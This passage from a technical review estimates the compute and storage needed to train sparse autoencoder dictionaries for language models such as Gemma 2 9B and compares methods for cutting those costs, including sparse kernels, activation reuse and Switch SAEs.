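Million-latent dictionaries on the residual stream at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would have 316 billion weights and take 3.0 × 10^22 operations to train, about 7% of the operations used to train the model. Running them all at once would take more than 17 times as many operations as running the model. Gemma Scope also covers the attention and MLP outputs at each layer, and offers about five sparsities for each location and width. Training a million-latent dictionary for every layer, location and sparsity would take slightly more compute than training Gemma 2 9B.

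Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent dictionaries only on the residual stream, at three layers each of the 2B and 9B models. Applying the training formula to the whole release, with five sparsities for each combination of model, layer, site and width, gives about 6 × 10^22 operations. The release has more than 400 such combinations, but the six with a million latents take about 30% of the operations.

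This estimate agrees well with the total Lieberum and colleagues reported for Gemma Scope, which was about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, or roughly 6.5 × 10^22 operations. That comparison leaves out the compute Google used to generate a larger model's predictions, which Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 23 petabytes) of activations.

Gemma Scope 2 was larger still. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Part of the increase came from dictionaries that span several layers. If latents at each layer can write to every later layer, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind trained such dictionaries across all layers only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

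Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens and split the work across processors in 512 parts. A dictionary this wide would have 120 billion weights even with activation vectors as short as Gemma's. At the team's batch size for most experiments, 131,072 tokens, the encoder outputs for one batch would fill 8 TiB at 32 bits, or 16 GiB for each part. TopK also requires the processors to compare their largest outputs on every token, since the top k may lie anywhere in the dictionary.

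Smaller projects use far less compute and storage. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAEs to choose training data for language models, reports training a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation vector at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B in 116 hours of A100 GPU time. With the same text and the same ratio, a dictionary for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352 hours, so training time depends on more than the number of operations. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes 36 dictionaries, trained on 150 million tokens, for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Each dictionary is 512 megabytes, and together they take up less space than one million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B.

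Even so, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, calls the computation SAEs require a major barrier to their wider use, because researchers usually train separate SAEs for each layer and often for several places within it.

### A complete dictionary

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than a frontier model contains, even at the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature at every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself, which "won't be tenable" without more efficient methods. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

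The Gemma example shows what this would mean. A dictionary of a billion latents for one layer would have about 7 trillion weights. The compute depends on how the number of training tokens grows with width:

| Training tokens | Compute, relative to training Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| 16 billion, as for a million latents | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 trillion, on OpenAI's convergence trend for GPT-4 | about 140 times |
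| 15 trillion, in proportion to width | about 1,500 times |

These figures cover one layer of a fairly small model. They support Anthropic's conclusion, though Templeton and colleagues also doubted that "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal.

### What lowers the bill

Sparse kernels skip the calculations for inactive latents. They are the safest way to save compute because they give the same results as the full calculation. At their theoretical best, they would cut the training operations in the example from 7.2 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^20. Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest widths. With these kernels, producing the activations takes more compute than training the dictionary on them.

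Reusing activations reduces that remaining cost. Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing the smallest set of activations that comes within 0.005 of the best explained variance, then repeating it for the rest of training. This cut storage by 8 to 64 times in their experiments. They give the compute saving as

N(G + S) / (UG + NS)

where N is the number of training tokens, U is the number of distinct ones, G is the cost of producing one activation and S is the cost of training on it. They tested widths only up to 128,000, where 160 million distinct activations were enough. If that number keeps growing in proportion to width, a million latents would need about 1.3 billion, which would reduce storage in the Gemma example from 209 TiB to about 17. Total compute would fall by only 15% without sparse kernels but by half with them. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, for which the model's forward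 pass is nearly the whole cost, 64 passes over the stored activations would cut compute more than elevenfold even without sparse kernels.

Koriagin and colleagues tested the effect on usefulness with 24 dictionaries of 16,000 to 64,000 latents. None of their SAEBench scores dropped sharply at the recommended amount of data, and sparse probing hardly changed. Automated interpretability reached its best range only with two to four times as much data, but the differences were small. Absorption increased with more varied data in the two wider sets of dictionaries. Each result comes from a single training run. With 128,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, halving the tolerated loss of explained variance reduced the storage saving from eight times to four.

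Switch SAEs often match the error of ordinary dictionaries with about a tenth of the training compute, and they also reduce the compute needed to run a wide dictionary. With 64 experts, the encoder of a million-latent dictionary would add less than 1% to the compute used to run Gemma 2 9B, though the dictionary would still have 7.5 billion weights to store.

The evidence on the quality of Switch SAEs is mixed. Mudide and colleagues trained one with eight experts and 65,536 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. It explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for a TopK dictionary of the same width, and recovered 98.9% of the loss, compared with 99.1%. On the MLP output of an early GPT-2 layer, the Switch design recovered only 70.1% of the loss, compared with 88.8% for TopK. Automated interpretability was similar when the two designs used equal compute. At equal width, descriptions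 of Switch latents were better at identifying passages that activated them but produced more false alarms. Mudide and colleagues did not test probing or steering, and they warn that duplicated latents might make steering harder.

The largest claimed saving is BeFOND's thousandfold cut in training tokens at equal sparse-probing scores. But those scores barely change with width, so matching them is an easy test for a dictionary of half a million latents.

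Another way to save compute is to start from an existing dictionary. McDougall and colleagues further trained their base-model dictionaries to get ones for chat models, and started their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. They report faster training but don't say how much compute this saved. In Google DeepMind's earlier test on harmful requests, further training on conversations gave probes about as good as retraining from scratch, which supports the approach for chat models.

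A dictionary for a narrow domain can be smaller because the domain's concepts appear more often in the training text. Whether this lowers the error depends on the domain. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, Koriagin and colleagues explained 71.6% of the variance on Python code, slightly more than on web text with 128,000 latents and the same number of tokens. But on mathematical text they explained 66.7%, compared with 68.0% on web text at the same width. They tested each dictionary on its own kind of text and ran no downstream tests on the code and mathematics dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on clinical text also had lower error than general ones.

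Some projects don't need a dictionary at every layer. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, describes finding circuits (the chains of latents through which a model computes an answer) with dictionaries placed only at intervals along the residual stream.

### The price of a doubling

At a fixed number of training tokens, each doubling of width adds twice as much compute as the previous one and reduces error by less. The table combines the compute for training dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B with 16 billion tokens and the errors that OpenAI's law for GPT-4 predicts at k = 32. It is only an illustration, because the law for Gemma may differ.

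| Doubling | Added weights | Added training operations | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 to 262,144 | 0.9 billion | 0.9 × 10^20 | 0.023 |
| 262,144 to 524,288 | 1.9 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.021 |
| 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 3.8 billion | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.019 |
| 1,048,576 to 2,097,152 | 7.5 billion | 7.2 × 10^20 | 0.017 |

By this measure, the last doubling takes about 11 times as much compute as the first for each unit of error it removes. If the number of training tokens also had to grow along OpenAI's convergence trend, the last doubling would add about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, twice the figure in the table.

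Koriagin and colleagues found similarly shrinking gains on Llama-3.1 8B. With 1.28 billion training tokens, successive doublings from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised explained variance by 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points.

For comparison, doubling k from 32 to 64 in a million-latent dictionary would reduce reconstruction error by 0.043 under the same law, more than twice the reduction from doubling the width. This would take almost no extra training compute, but users would have twice as many active latents to interpret on each token.

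### The widths people choose

Google DeepMind released dictionaries of a million latents for every Gemma 3 model, but the team suggests about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active, for most people who want to steer a model or find latents linked to a behaviour. It says 16,000 or 65,000 may also be useful. For tracing circuits, wider dictionaries show more detail but can require so much computation that the team suggests 16,000 latents may be the better choice.

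On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries improved reconstruction but did not significantly change automated interpretability. In the illustration above, going from 262,144 latents to a million would quadruple the training compute and reduce the error by 0.04, about a tenth of the total.

Other researchers also tend to stay well below a million latents. Wang and colleagues used 16,384 in each of the 90 dictionaries they needed to compare interpretability and steering. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 26,624 latents for Qwen3-4B, with 192 active per token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses 131,072 latents at each of 16 layers of a small model, with 32 active. Together, those 16 dictionaries have about 8.6 billion weights, only slightly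 more than a single million-latent dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B.
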